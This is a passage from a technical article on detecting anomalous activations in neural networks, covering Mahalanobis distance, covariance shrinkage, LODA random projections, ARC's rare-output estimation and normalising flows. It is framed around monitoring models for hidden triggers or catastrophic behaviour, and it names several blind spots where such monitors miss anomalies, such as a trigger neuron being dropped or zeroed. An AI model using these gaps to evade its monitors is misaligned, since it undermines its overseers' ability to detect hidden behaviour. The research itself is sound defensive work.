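p(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) × |Σ|^(−1/2) × exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where |Σ| is the determinant of the matrix and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. Taking the negative logarithm gives the anomaly score

−log p(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) + ½ log|Σ| + (d/2) log 2π.

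The last two terms are the same for every input, so they don't affect the ranking, and neither does the factor of ½. What remains is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

If every covariance is zero, Σ is diagonal, and inverting it just means replacing each variance σ_j² with 1/σ_j². The formula then becomes

D²(x) = (x₁ − μ₁)²/σ₁² + (x₂ − μ₂)²/σ₂² + … + (x_d − μ_d)²/σ_d².

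Each term is the square of a z-score, the number of standard deviations between a neuron's activation and its mean. Adding the terms gives the sum of marginal scores from the first section, with a Gaussian curve in place of each histogram. The diagonal version therefore assumes that the neurons' activations are independent, unlike the full version.

With exact means and covariances, both versions of the squared distance have a mean of d over normal inputs. If the activations are Gaussian, the full version has a standard deviation of √(2d), which is about 90 for 4,096 neurons.

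### Two neurons with a correlation of 0.99

Suppose two neurons each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99, so their activations are usually close to each other. In both of the activation vectors (2, 2) and (2, −2), each neuron is two standard deviations from its mean, so both vectors have a diagonal score of 2² + 2² = 8.

For two such neurons with correlation ρ, the full formula works out to

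D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

The score is 0.08/0.0199, or about 4, for (2, 2) and 15.92/0.0199, or 800, for (2, −2). If the activations are Gaussian, about one normal input in seven scores at least as high as (2, 2), while the chance of a score of at least 800 is around 10⁻¹⁷⁴.

A change of coordinates makes the reason for the difference easier to see. Let u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. These are uncorrelated. The variance of u is 1.99, because the neurons rise and fall together, and the variance of v is 0.01, because they rarely differ by much. Dividing u and v by their standard deviations gives both a variance of 1. This is called whitening, and the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance from the mean in the whitened coordinates. In these coordinates, (2, 2) is 2.0 units from the mean and (2, −2) is 28.3 units from it.

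The same procedure works for any number of neurons. The directions are the principal components of the reference data, and the variance along each one is an eigenvalue λ of the covariance matrix. With y_i for the new vector's coordinate along direction i, measured from the mean,

D² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d.

This also solves the problem of repeated evidence. If 900 neurons have a correlation of 0.99 between every pair and all are three standard deviations above their means, the diagonal score is 900 × 9 = 8,100. In the full score, the direction in which they all rise together has a variance of 891, so the state adds only 8,100/891, or about 9, which is what a single neuron would add.

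The Mahalanobis distance can still miss anomalies that a histogram would find. For the earlier neuron whose activations cluster near 0 and near 1, the mean is 0.5, so an activation of 0.5 gets the lowest possible anomaly score. The distance also misses dependence that does not show up in any pair of neurons, as in the example of three neurons where the number that are on is always even.

### Estimating eight million covariances

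For 4,096 activations, the covariance matrix has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2 = 8,390,656 distinct entries, compared with 4,096 variances for the diagonal version. It stores one number for each pair of activations, where the pair histograms stored a table of 100 cells, so it takes 34 MB instead of 3.4 GB for the same layer. Scoring one vector takes about 17 million multiplications.

The Gaussian assumption removes the exponential growth in the required sample size, but the monitor still requires more reference inputs than there are neurons. A set of n reference vectors varies in at most n − 1 directions around its mean, just as two points always lie on a line and three always lie on a plane. If n is no larger than d, the reference data have zero variance in at least one direction, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse and the formula for D² divides by zero.

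The estimated covariance matrix can be inverted once there are a few more inputs than neurons, but an accurate inverse requires many more. According to *Stable Estimation of a Covariance Matrix Guided by Nuclear Norm Penalties* (2013), the estimated matrix is often ill-conditioned, with a very large ratio between its largest and smallest eigenvalues, unless the number of inputs n greatly exceeds the number of neurons d. *An Orthogonally Equivariant Estimator of the Covariance Matrix in High Dimensions* (2017) attributes this to bias in both eigenvalues, with the largest estimated too high and the smallest too low. The smallest is too low because it is the variance in the direction where the sample varies least, and the sample may vary least in that direction partly by chance.

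The Marčenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory gives the size of the effect. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the estimated eigenvalues range from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². The last column below gives the average score of new normal inputs if the activations are Gaussian. With the exact covariance matrix, this average would be 4,096.

| Reference inputs, for 4,096 neurons | Smallest estimated variance | Largest estimated variance | Average score of a new normal input |
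|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.09 | 2.91 | 8,200 |
| 40,960 | 0.47 | 1.73 | 4,550 |
| 409,600 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 4,140 |

In the first row, the direction with the smallest estimated variance gets nearly 12 times the weight it should have, so the least reliable eigenvalues have the most influence on the score. The inputs used to fit the matrix would still have an average score of 4,096, and a threshold based on their scores would cause a false alarm on practically every new input. Using held-out inputs would correct the threshold but not the weights.

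### Shrinkage, pseudo-inverses and truncation

Shrinkage pulls the estimated eigenvalues towards their average m. It replaces the estimated covariance matrix S with a mixture,

(1 − α) × S + α × m × I,

where I is the identity matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. An eigenvalue λ becomes (1 − α)λ + αm, which is always positive if α is, so the mixture has an inverse even with fewer inputs than neurons. As *Covariance Estimation* (2012) recounts, Ledoit and Wolf derived a formula in 2004 that estimates the best α from the data. A simpler variant, which *COMBOOD* (2026) uses, adds a constant to every variance. As the constant grows, the score approaches the Euclidean distance, apart from its scale. If one shrinks only the covariances towards zero, the score approaches the diagonal one instead.

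The pseudo-inverse inverts the eigenvalues above zero and ignores every direction in which the reference data do not vary. This makes the formula computable, but it can hide the clearest anomalies. If two neurons are exactly equal on every reference input, their difference has zero variance, so (2, −2) gets a score of 0. For the same reason, the neuron carrying the "day 50" check in Xu's example would not affect the score. With shrinkage, this neuron would get a variance of αm. If m = 1 and α = 0.1, a jump of 5 in its activation would add 250 to the score, which is nearly three times the score's usual standard deviation with 4,096 neurons. A jump of 1 would add only 10, too little to stand out.

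Truncation keeps the principal components with the largest variance and drops the rest. *ReMaD* (2026), which uses the distance to classify inputs and detect anomalies, argues that the small components contain mostly noise, which whitening would magnify. Its detector keeps enough components to account for 95% of the variance when the distribution has heavy tails. In the two-neuron example, the sum of the neurons accounts for 99.5% of the variance, so the same rule would drop the difference.

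| Method, with a correlation of 0.99 | Score of (2, 2) | Score of (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal covariance | 8 | 8 |
| Full covariance | 4.0 | 800 |
| Full covariance, shrunk with α = 0.1 | 4.2 | 73 |
| First principal component only | 4.0 | 0 |

Shrinkage weakens the signal but keeps the right order, while truncation reverses the order. Whether truncation helps in practice depends on whether the small components mostly carry noise or signs of anomalies, which in turn depends on the number of reference inputs.

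*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) tests the distance in systems that work out what a user wants from a short text. With five examples per class and a covariance estimated from just 60 data points, the distance computed with the pseudo-inverse was poor at recognising requests outside the known classes. The paper proposes using estimators such as Ledoit and Wolf's, which suit samples much smaller than the number of dimensions.

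### When ignoring covariances works better

When there are few enough observations, a model can do better by ignoring the covariances than by estimating them. Bickel and Levina proved this for classifiers in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (2004). They had noticed that classifiers that wrongly assumed independence often did better on images of textures, and other researchers had reported the same for gene activity.

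Their theorem concerns two classes with Gaussian distributions that have different means but the same covariance matrix. Fisher's rule estimates the means and the full covariance matrix and assigns a new observation to the more probable class. If there are too few observations to invert the matrix, it uses the pseudo-inverse. The independence rule, or naive Bayes, does the same after setting every covariance to zero. Bickel and Levina compare the worst-case error of the two rules over all problems that meet three conditions:

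- The Mahalanobis distance between the two class means is at least some constant c.
- The eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix lie between two fixed positive numbers.
- The coordinates of the means fade out along the list of variables, fast enough that one can estimate the means from limited data.

If the number of variables d grows faster than the number of observations n, so that d/n goes to infinity, the worst-case error of Fisher's rule approaches 50%, which is no better than guessing. The independence rule needs only that (log d)/n goes to zero. Its worst-case error then approaches the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds

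c × √K / (1 + K),

where K is the largest possible ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Uncorrelated variables have K = 1, and the independence rule is then as good as any rule can be.

Fisher's rule fails because the pseudo-inverse keeps only the directions that the observations span, roughly n out of d. If these directions are essentially random, as they are when the variables are independent, they contain only about n/d of the squared difference between the means. With 100 observations of 4,096 variables, this is around 2%.

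For c = 4, the best possible error is 2.3%. The upper bound on the independence rule's error is 6.8% with K = 5 and 24% with K = 30. Bickel and Levina give 30 as a rough figure for K in a leukaemia dataset on which the independence rule did much better than Fisher's. The theorem gives no useful bound if K is unlimited. If every pair of variables has the same positive correlation, K grows with the number of variables, and the worst-case error of the independence rule also approaches 50%. A cause that affects every neuron in a layer would produce this kind of correlation.

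Fan and Fan showed that even the independence rule can do no better than guessing when it uses every variable, because small errors in the estimated means add up. With plenty of data, using the full covariance matrix is more accurate than using the independence rule. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) gives an example with a known covariance matrix in which Fisher's rule, which uses the full matrix, has an error of 6.7% and the independence rule 30.9%.

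The theorem is about classification, not anomaly detection. A classifier is trained on examples of both classes, which show the direction in which they differ. Suppose the two highly correlated neurons have a mean of (0, 0) in one class and (2, −2) in the other. The independence rule draws its boundary at x₁ − x₂ = 2, which separates the classes almost perfectly, since the difference between the neurons has a standard deviation of only 0.14. Ignoring the correlation doesn't make this classifier less accurate. An anomaly detector with the same diagonal matrix is fitted without examples of the second class, and it gives (2, −2) the same score as (2, 2).

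The result about Fisher's rule also assumes far fewer reference inputs than neurons, whereas many monitors have far more. It is a good reason to distrust a full covariance matrix estimated from a small reference set, but it doesn't show that a diagonal score would detect more anomalies.

### The detector on image classifiers

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced the Mahalanobis distance as a way to detect anomalous inputs to already trained image classifiers. The method computes the mean activation vector of each class in the layer before the output, and a single covariance matrix of the deviations from these class means. The anomaly score of a new image is the squared Mahalanobis distance from its activation vector to the nearest class mean.

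Lee and colleagues chose a shared covariance matrix because of its link to the softmax layer, the usual output layer of a classifier. If the activations for each class are Gaussian with the same covariance, the probability of each class given the activations has exactly the form that a softmax layer computes. This suggests that the activations might be Gaussian but doesn't prove it, since other distributions can lead to the same form. As a check, Lee and colleagues classified images by the nearest class mean, which was about as accurate as the network's own output.

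They also added two refinements. One changes each image slightly to reduce its distance to the nearest class, which tends to reduce the distance more for normal images than for anomalies. The other combines the scores from several layers, with weights from a logistic regression. The table gives the results for a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as anomalies. ODIN is another detection method that uses the network's output probabilities and also adjusts the image.

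| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| With adjusted images | 0.983 | 7.7% |
| With several layers | 0.984 | 8.6% |
| With both | 0.991 | 3.6% |

The plain distance did worse than ODIN, so the method's lead over ODIN comes from the refinements. These need tuning, which Lee and colleagues did on 1,000 normal images and 1,000 anomalies from the same source as the test anomalies. When they tuned on adversarial examples instead, the AUROC in this test fell from 0.991 to 0.955. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with photographs of rooms and buildings from the LSUN dataset as anomalies, it fell from 0.982 to 0.823.

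Tuning on the wrong anomalies can even make the detector worse than chance. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tuned the full detector for the same CIFAR-100 network on house numbers and tested it on LSUN, where its AUROC was 0.434. When they tuned it on Tiny ImageNet, it reached 0.984 on LSUN and 0.909 on house numbers. Someone who doesn't know what the anomalies will look like can't tell which of these results to expect.

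Lee and colleagues also tested their detector on adversarial examples. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, it had an AUROC of 0.958 against the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 0.559 for a combination of kernel density and the network's confidence. Its AUROC was still 0.939 when they tuned it only on a simpler attack. As in the tests of surprise adequacy, none of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

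Earlier layers often gave better scores than the last one. *TrustMix* (2026) reports the same for deeper networks and averages the distance over several blocks, which avoids tuning weights. But the multi-layer version did worse than the single-layer one in the CIFAR-100 benchmark where NAC-UE did well.

### Which directions carry the signal

Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted that the detector worked for the reason its inventors gave. A softmax layer classifies mostly by the angle of the activation vector, so the classes should spread out from the origin like spokes, each with its own covariance. They split the sum of y_i²/λ_i into parts to find out what the distance was detecting. They used the 512-dimensional last layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, again with house numbers as anomalies.

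| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 512 components | 0.939 |
| Components 1 to 9 | 0.881 |
| Components 10 to 512 | 0.941 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.893 |
| One Gaussian for all classes together, all components | 0.939 |

The first nine components account for about 70% of the variance, yet dropping them did no harm. These components contain nearly everything that the classifier uses. A logistic regression on the first nine alone classified images with 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512, while one on the other 503 reached only 20.5%. The detector's signal therefore comes mostly from directions that hardly matter for the network's answer. On normal images the activations barely move in these directions, and on anomalies they move more. The last row of the table points the same way, because a single Gaussian that ignores the classes altogether did just as well. (Kamoi and Kobayashi call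 this the "marginal" distance, but it uses the full covariance matrix and does not treat neurons as independent.)

This is the opposite of the reasoning behind truncation in *ReMaD*. The number of reference inputs probably explains part of the conflict. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, about 100 for each of the 512 dimensions, so by the formula above the eigenvalues are accurate to within about 20%. A small eigenvalue then means that normal images really do vary little in that direction, whereas with one or two inputs per dimension it could be an accident of the sample.

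Some anomalies lie in directions with large variance, and whitening can make them harder to detect. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) finds that shrinkage can recover only part of this loss. A rough calculation shows why whitening can hurt. A shift of five standard deviations along one direction adds about 25 to the score. With 512 directions, the score of normal inputs has a standard deviation of √(2 × 512) = 32, so the shift does not stand out from the ordinary variation in the other 511. A histogram along that one direction would show the shift clearly, but only if one knew which direction to check.

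*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) measures how far apart normal inputs and anomalies lie along each dimension, and compares this separation with the error rate as dimensions are removed one at a time. Stronger separation did not always lead to better detection.

### Vector length and the Gaussian assumption

On large image networks, the detector's performance varies widely and has little to do with how well the networks classify. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein compare two transformers trained on ImageNet. One, a SwinV2, classified 87.1% of images correctly, but with the Mahalanobis distance it had an FPR95 of 58.2% on the NINCO set of anomalies. The other was less accurate, at 84.5%, but had a much better FPR95 of 31.3%.

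They traced the difference to the length of the activation vectors. In a Gaussian distribution with about a thousand dimensions, the vectors of a class should all have nearly the same length, because the random variation of so many coordinates averages out. In the SwinV2 network, the lengths varied far more than this, both within classes and between them. Long vectors got high anomaly scores and short ones got low scores, whether or not the image was normal. Many anomalies produced short vectors and so passed as normal. Images of a single colour often went undetected because they cause little activity in the network and so produce short vectors.

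Rescaling every vector to length 1 removes these differences. For the SwinV2 network, it lowered the FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. It also made the variances of the classes more alike, as using a shared covariance matrix assumes. The ordinary distance had an error rate of at least 10% on ten of 17 kinds of simple synthetic images. After rescaling, the error rate was below 10% on all 17.

Across 44 ImageNet networks and five sets of anomalies, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. FPR95 rose for three networks, two of which were transformers whose vector lengths were already close to what a Gaussian would give. The third was a ResNet-50, where it rose from 49.5% to 52.0%, but it fell from 95.5% to 44.5% for another ResNet-50 trained with a different method. So the training method can affect this detector's performance more than the architecture does.

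Dividing by the length also discards information. If an anomaly doubled every activation without changing their proportions, the normalised vector and the score would stay the same. Müller and Hein's results show that normalising usually improves detection in image classifiers despite this loss, but they don't show that length is irrelevant in other networks. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on their version by using how much the distances to the different class means vary, as well as the distance to the nearest one.

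Even after normalisation, a single covariance matrix for all classes is a compromise. A separate matrix for each class could fit that class's shape more closely, but would need a large sample from each class. In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025), a model with a full matrix per class stopped improving at 128 dimensions, where each matrix has 8,256 distinct entries. Models with diagonal matrices did considerably better, especially on anomalies close to the normal data. One of them also beat the shared full matrix on those anomalies at every number of dimensions tested, though on more distant anomalies it was ahead only in lower dimensions.

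This resembles Bickel and Levina's result, but in anomaly detection. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring covariances. A diagonal model has few enough parameters to estimate separate variances for each class, while the shared covariance matrix gives every class the same shape, so some of the advantage may come from treating the classes separately.

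## Histograms along chosen directions

Two neurons may depend on each other even when their sum and difference are independent of each other. A monitor can therefore build histograms of such combinations instead of individual neurons. These histograms need no more data, and they can reveal anomalies that no single neuron shows. Each combination is a weighted sum of activations, which is the position of the activation vector along some direction, so the method depends on choosing good directions.

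### Independence depends on the coordinates

The first section described two neurons that are always both on (1) or both off (0). On reference inputs, the sum of their activations is 0 half the time and 2 half the time, while the difference is always 0. A constant is independent of everything, so one histogram of the sum and one of the difference give the exact joint distribution. If only one neuron is on, the sum is 1 and the difference is 1 or −1. None of these values occurs on reference inputs, so either histogram is enough to detect this pattern, which the histograms of the individual neurons miss.

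For the two Gaussian neurons with a correlation of 0.99, whitening found the same two directions from the covariance matrix. Whitening is enough when the joint distribution is Gaussian, because uncorrelated coordinates are then independent.

In other distributions, uncorrelated coordinates can depend strongly on each other. Suppose the reference vectors take only the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), each a quarter of the time. Both coordinates have a mean of 0, and every vector has a 0 in one of them, so their covariance is 0. But if the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0.

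| Vector | True probability | Score from the two coordinates | Score from their sum and difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 bits | infinite |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 4 bits | infinite |

The vector (0, 0) never occurs, but histograms of the two coordinates give it a lower score than any normal vector, because 0 is the most common value of each coordinate. The sum and the difference of the coordinates are independent, and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so their histograms give the exact joint score. The covariance matrix can't be used to choose between these two pairs of variables, because the variables within each pair are uncorrelated and have equal variances. For the same reason, whitening determines the directions only up to a rotation.

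### Random directions

Pevný (2016), in *Loda*, avoids the choice by using many random directions. His detector, LODA (for "lightweight on-line detector of anomalies"), works as follows:

1. Out of d features, pick about √d at random. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, this means 64.
2. Give each chosen feature a random weight from a standard Gaussian distribution, and give all the others a weight of 0.
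3. Compute the weighted sum for every reference input and build a histogram of the results.
4. Repeat with new features and weights until there are k histograms.

With w₁ to wₖ for the vectors of weights, the anomaly score of a new input is the average

score(x) = −(1/k) × [log p₁(w₁·x) + … + log pₖ(wₖ·x)],

where p₁ is the density from the first histogram and w₁·x is the first weighted sum. A standard formula sets the number of bins in each histogram by weighing how well it fits the data against a penalty for extra bins. LODA stops adding histograms when one more would change the scores only about 1% as much as the first addition did. None of this requires examples of anomalies, unlike the tuning of NAC-UE.

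If the k weighted sums were independent, the score would be their exact joint score divided by k. Pevný acknowledges that they almost never are. He suggests that the resulting errors may partly cancel, as they can in naive Bayes classifiers, but the conditions for this are hard to check in practice.

A random direction can reveal a broken correlation because normal inputs vary little along some directions. The table shows this for the two neurons with a correlation of 0.99, where (2, −2) breaks the correlation and (2, 2) does not.

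| Weights on the two neurons | Standard deviation on normal inputs | (2, 2), in standard deviations from the mean | (2, −2), in standard deviations from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 and −0.3 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 1 and −0.8 | 0.24 | 1.7 | 15.2 |

When a direction gives the two activations weights of opposite sign, they nearly cancel on normal inputs but add up on (2, −2). About 24% of random directions put (2, −2) more than five standard deviations from the mean, and none puts (2, 2) much more than two from it. A few random histograms are therefore likely to detect the mismatch without anyone specifying which correlation to check.

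This works less well in a large layer, because each weighted sum then mixes 64 neurons. Suppose a sum includes both correlated neurons, and the other 62 are independent with a variance of 1. The sum has a standard deviation of about 8 on normal inputs, but the mismatch typically shifts it by only about 3. In a table with 16 features, each sum mixes only four of them, so success on small tables doesn't guarantee success on activations.

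Projections onto random directions also mostly reflect the components with the highest variance. In the ResNet layer that Kamoi and Kobayashi examined, a typical random projection would get most of its variance from the nine components that the Mahalanobis detector did not need. Whitening the activations first would remove this imbalance but would again require estimating the full covariance matrix.

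### The cost and accuracy of LODA

In one of Pevný's speed tests, LODA used an average of 140 histograms with 16 bins each. With the same settings, scoring a vector of 4,096 activations would take 140 × 64 = 8,960 multiplications, compared with about 17 million for the Mahalanobis distance. The histograms would have 2,240 bins in total, compared with more than 800 million cells for the pair histograms.

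However, with 140 sums over a large layer, each neuron would appear in about two sums on average, and 11% of the neurons would appear in none. Any given pair would have only a 3% chance of appearing together in at least one sum. A monitor with these settings could easily leave out the neuron carrying the "day 50" check in Xu's example. Including a given pair once on average would take about 4,160 histograms, which is still far fewer than one for every pair.

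Pevný tested LODA on anomaly detection problems built from 36 public datasets, varying how hard the anomalies were to find, how closely they clustered and what fraction of the data they made up. He also compared it with a version with one histogram per feature, which is essentially HBOS. LODA ranked better at four of the five anomaly rates, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.028). This comparison isolates the effect of the directions better than most of the tests in earlier sections, because both detectors average one-dimensional histograms.

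LODA did not clearly beat the methods that use dependence more directly. Its six competitors included kNN, LOF, principal components and a method that predicts each feature from the others. Most of the detectors did not differ markedly in statistical tests. When the training data contained many anomalies, or when these clustered together, kNN and LOF deteriorated more than LODA. But kNN did best when the training data was clean, as it would be for a monitor with a trusted reference set.

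The largest test was to separate links in spam emails from ordinary ones, using 2.4 million web links with 3.2 million features each. Only LODA and isolation forest could process this data directly. Isolation forest performed close to chance, while LODA was significantly better and more than 15 times as fast. Pevný then reduced the data to 500 random combinations of features so that the other methods could run. There, kNN was the most accurate, followed by principal components and LODA, but kNN took 140 seconds to process a day's links, compared with 1.2 seconds for LODA.

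LODA can also indicate which features made an input unusual. It ranks each feature by comparing the scores from histograms that include it with the scores from those that don't. On average, the top quarter of features detected anomalies about as well as the full set. A similar ranking of neurons would help a person reviewing flagged inputs, but with each neuron in only about two histograms, the comparison would be too noisy. A reliable ranking would require many more than 140 histograms.

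LODA performs poorly when normal data surround the anomalies, as when anomalies lie inside the curve of a banana-shaped set of normal points. Adding directions doesn't always solve this problem. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and its normal activation vectors all have length 1 and are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere. Their positions along any direction are then spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the centre of the sphere gets the same score as a normal vector, however many histograms there are. With more than three neurons, the centre gets a more normal score than the normal vectors do, because their positions along any direction cluster around 0, where the centre lies. A histogram of the vectors' length would reveal the anomaly, but length is a nonlinear function of the activations. Normalising flows can learn nonlinear coordinates of this kind.

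### Recombining two parts of an activation vector

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, chose a single direction to suit their task and assumed independence only between that direction and everything else. They wanted to estimate tail probabilities, not flag inputs. Specifically, they estimated how often a language model given random inputs would produce a particular token next, even if this happened too rarely to show up in a sample. The work was part of ARC's research on estimating how likely a model is to behave catastrophically.

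Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) runs the model on n random inputs and, for each one, records the activation vector just before the model's last step. That step multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a number, called a logit, for each possible token, and the model outputs the token with the highest logit. QLD whitens the n vectors, finds the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the target token, and uses its direction. If the activations were Gaussian, this vector would be the most likely of all those that produce the target token.

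QLD then splits each whitened vector into a part a along this direction and a remainder b. Whitening ensures that a and b are uncorrelated, and QLD also assumes that they are independent. Any a could then occur with any b, so QLD combines the a from each input with the b from every input, which gives n² synthetic vectors from n inputs. The estimate is the share of these vectors for which the model would output the target token.

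For example, suppose the target token requires an unusually high value of a and an unusual remainder b, and each occurs on one input in 10,000. If the two are independent, the token has a probability of 1 in 100 million. A sample of 65,536 inputs would almost certainly contain no input with both, but it would contain about seven high values of a and seven suitable remainders. Pairing every a with every remainder gives 4.3 billion synthetic vectors, of which around 43 have both, matching the true probability. But if the two always occurred together, the true probability would be 1 in 10,000, and the estimate could be 10,000 times too low.

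A program can avoid going through all 4.3 billion combinations because, for any remainder b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval. It sorts the observed values of a and looks up how many lie in each interval, so most of the computation is running the model on the original inputs.

QLD's advantage over ordinary sampling depends on how evenly a and b contribute to the output. Wu and Hilton calculate it for the case where a and b are single Gaussian numbers. With an even split, QLD needs about p^(−1/2) samples to detect an output of probability p. If b counts twice as much as a, it needs about p^(−5/9), and if only one part matters, it needs 1/p, the same as ordinary sampling. For a probability of one in a billion, that is about 32,000, 100,000 and a billion samples. In the tested models, a has one dimension and b has 511, so the split is close to even only if the chosen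 direction matters far more than an average one.

QLD makes a much weaker assumption than a set of single-neuron histograms. It keeps each b as observed, with all the dependence among its 511 dimensions. But it doesn't estimate the density of b, so it can't provide an anomaly score for a new vector. It also chooses its direction from the target token, whereas monitoring usually isn't aimed at a particular output.

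### How accurate the estimates were

Wu and Hilton tested QLD on transformers with one, two and four layers, each with 512 activations at the final step. The inputs came from eight random sources, such as Python tokens, English words and Spanish tokens, with every token drawn independently. They estimated the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source. They then selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, usually 256 for each model and source, and allowed each method about 65,536 runs. At the bottom of this range, the estimates of the true probabilities are based on only about four occurrences.

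For a true probability p and an estimate q, the error measure is the Itakura–Saito loss,

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero if the estimate is exact and depends only on the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The methods often produced estimates of zero, for which the loss is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve. They tested the curve on tokens they had not used to fit it.

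They compared QLD with a simple Gaussian fit and with importance sampling. The Gaussian fit models the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit, then extrapolates to the point where the gap closes. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target token more likely, then reweights the results to correct for the change. One version chooses the token at each position independently, and the other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so that tokens can depend on each other. The constant in the table is the best single guess for all tokens, and it performs about as well as ordinary sampling.

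| Average loss over eight sources (lower is better) | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, dependent tokens | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

QLD was better than the Gaussian fit on average but worse than both kinds of importance sampling. It had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and source, Spanish tokens with the one-layer model. On the four-layer model, it did worse than the Gaussian fit on three of the eight sources. Its advantage over the constant also shrank as the models got larger. So did that of importance sampling with independent tokens, which Wu and Hilton attribute to more complex interactions between tokens in larger models.

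With many more samples than the standard budget, QLD improved but levelled off before matching importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the independence assumption is at fault, since the error from an uneven split between a and b disappears with enough samples. The two parts are uncorrelated by construction, so the remaining error shows that uncorrelated parts of real activations can depend on each other strongly enough to affect the estimate. However, these are the final activations of small models, and the error is in estimates for very rare outputs. The same dependence may have little effect on how a detector ranks more common anomalies.

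Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the target. This can be infeasible if, for example, the model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, but the probability of a given hash is still easy to estimate by treating the output as random. The Alignment Research Center's summary of the work, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, adds that QLD would also work in its current form on inputs whose tokens depend on each other, though the experiments did not test this.

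### Adding correlations that have an explanation

QLD assumes independence whether or not there is any reason to expect it in the network. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose using the assumption more cautiously, as a default to be revised when there is an argument that the quantities are related. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires 20 features to be active at once. If each is active on 1% of inputs, the default estimate is 10⁻⁴⁰. If an analysis of the network then showed that one cause activates all 20, the estimate would rise to as much as 1%.

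Covariance propagation applies this idea to a whole network. It starts with the means and variances of the inputs and calculates those of each later quantity from the network's operations. For example, the mean of a product is the product of the factors' means plus the covariance between the factors, which is set to zero by default. If both factors are copies of one input with mean 0 and variance 1, the default gives a mean of 0. Adding the covariance explained by the shared input gives the correct mean, 1. The full version tracks every covariance and models each layer's activations as Gaussian. To score an input, one could add up −log p for its activations over all the layers. Apart from a constant, each layer's term would be half a squared Mahalanobis distance, but with a covariance matrix derived from the network's weights instead of from a sample. If two neurons became unusually active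 together for a reason missing from the explanation, the score would count both as evidence. If the explanation left out a correlation that normally occurs, the same would happen on normal inputs and cause false alarms.

By September 2024, the Alignment Research Center had described this Gaussian method and a variant that represents each layer as a sum of independent features, but neither had beaten importance sampling in its experiments. It also acknowledged fundamental flaws in modelling a network one layer at a time. For example, one layer might compute a scrambled bit from the input, and the next might recompute that bit and check that the two match. The check always succeeds, but a model that treats the scrambled bit as random would assign success a probability of only one half. More generally, Christiano and colleagues left open whether any procedure can accept all sound arguments for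 a correlation without also accepting spurious ones.

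## Learned joint densities: normalising flows

A normalising flow is a neural network trained to map vectors to new coordinates in which the reference data follow a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. Whitening does this with a linear map, but a flow's map can be nonlinear, so it can also straighten curved shapes in the data that a covariance matrix doesn't describe. The map has to be invertible, so the new coordinates determine the original vector exactly.

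### The change-of-variables formula

If f is the map and z = f(x) the new coordinates of an activation vector x, the joint density of x follows from

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first term is the log density of the Gaussian at the new coordinates. In the second term, ∂f/∂x is the matrix of partial derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f stretches volume around x. If f doubles the width of a small interval, the same probability spreads over twice the space, so the density in the old coordinates is twice the density in the new ones.

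For 4,096 activations, a general determinant takes about 4,096³, or 70 billion, operations per vector. Most flows avoid this with coupling layers. A coupling layer splits the vector into two parts, A and B, leaves A unchanged, and computes

new B = (B + t(A)) × exp(s(A)),

where s and t are neural networks. Since A is unchanged, a program can compute t(A) and s(A) again and undo the step. The log of the determinant is just the sum of the outputs of s. The next layer swaps the roles of the two parts, and a stack of such layers can bend the space in complicated ways.

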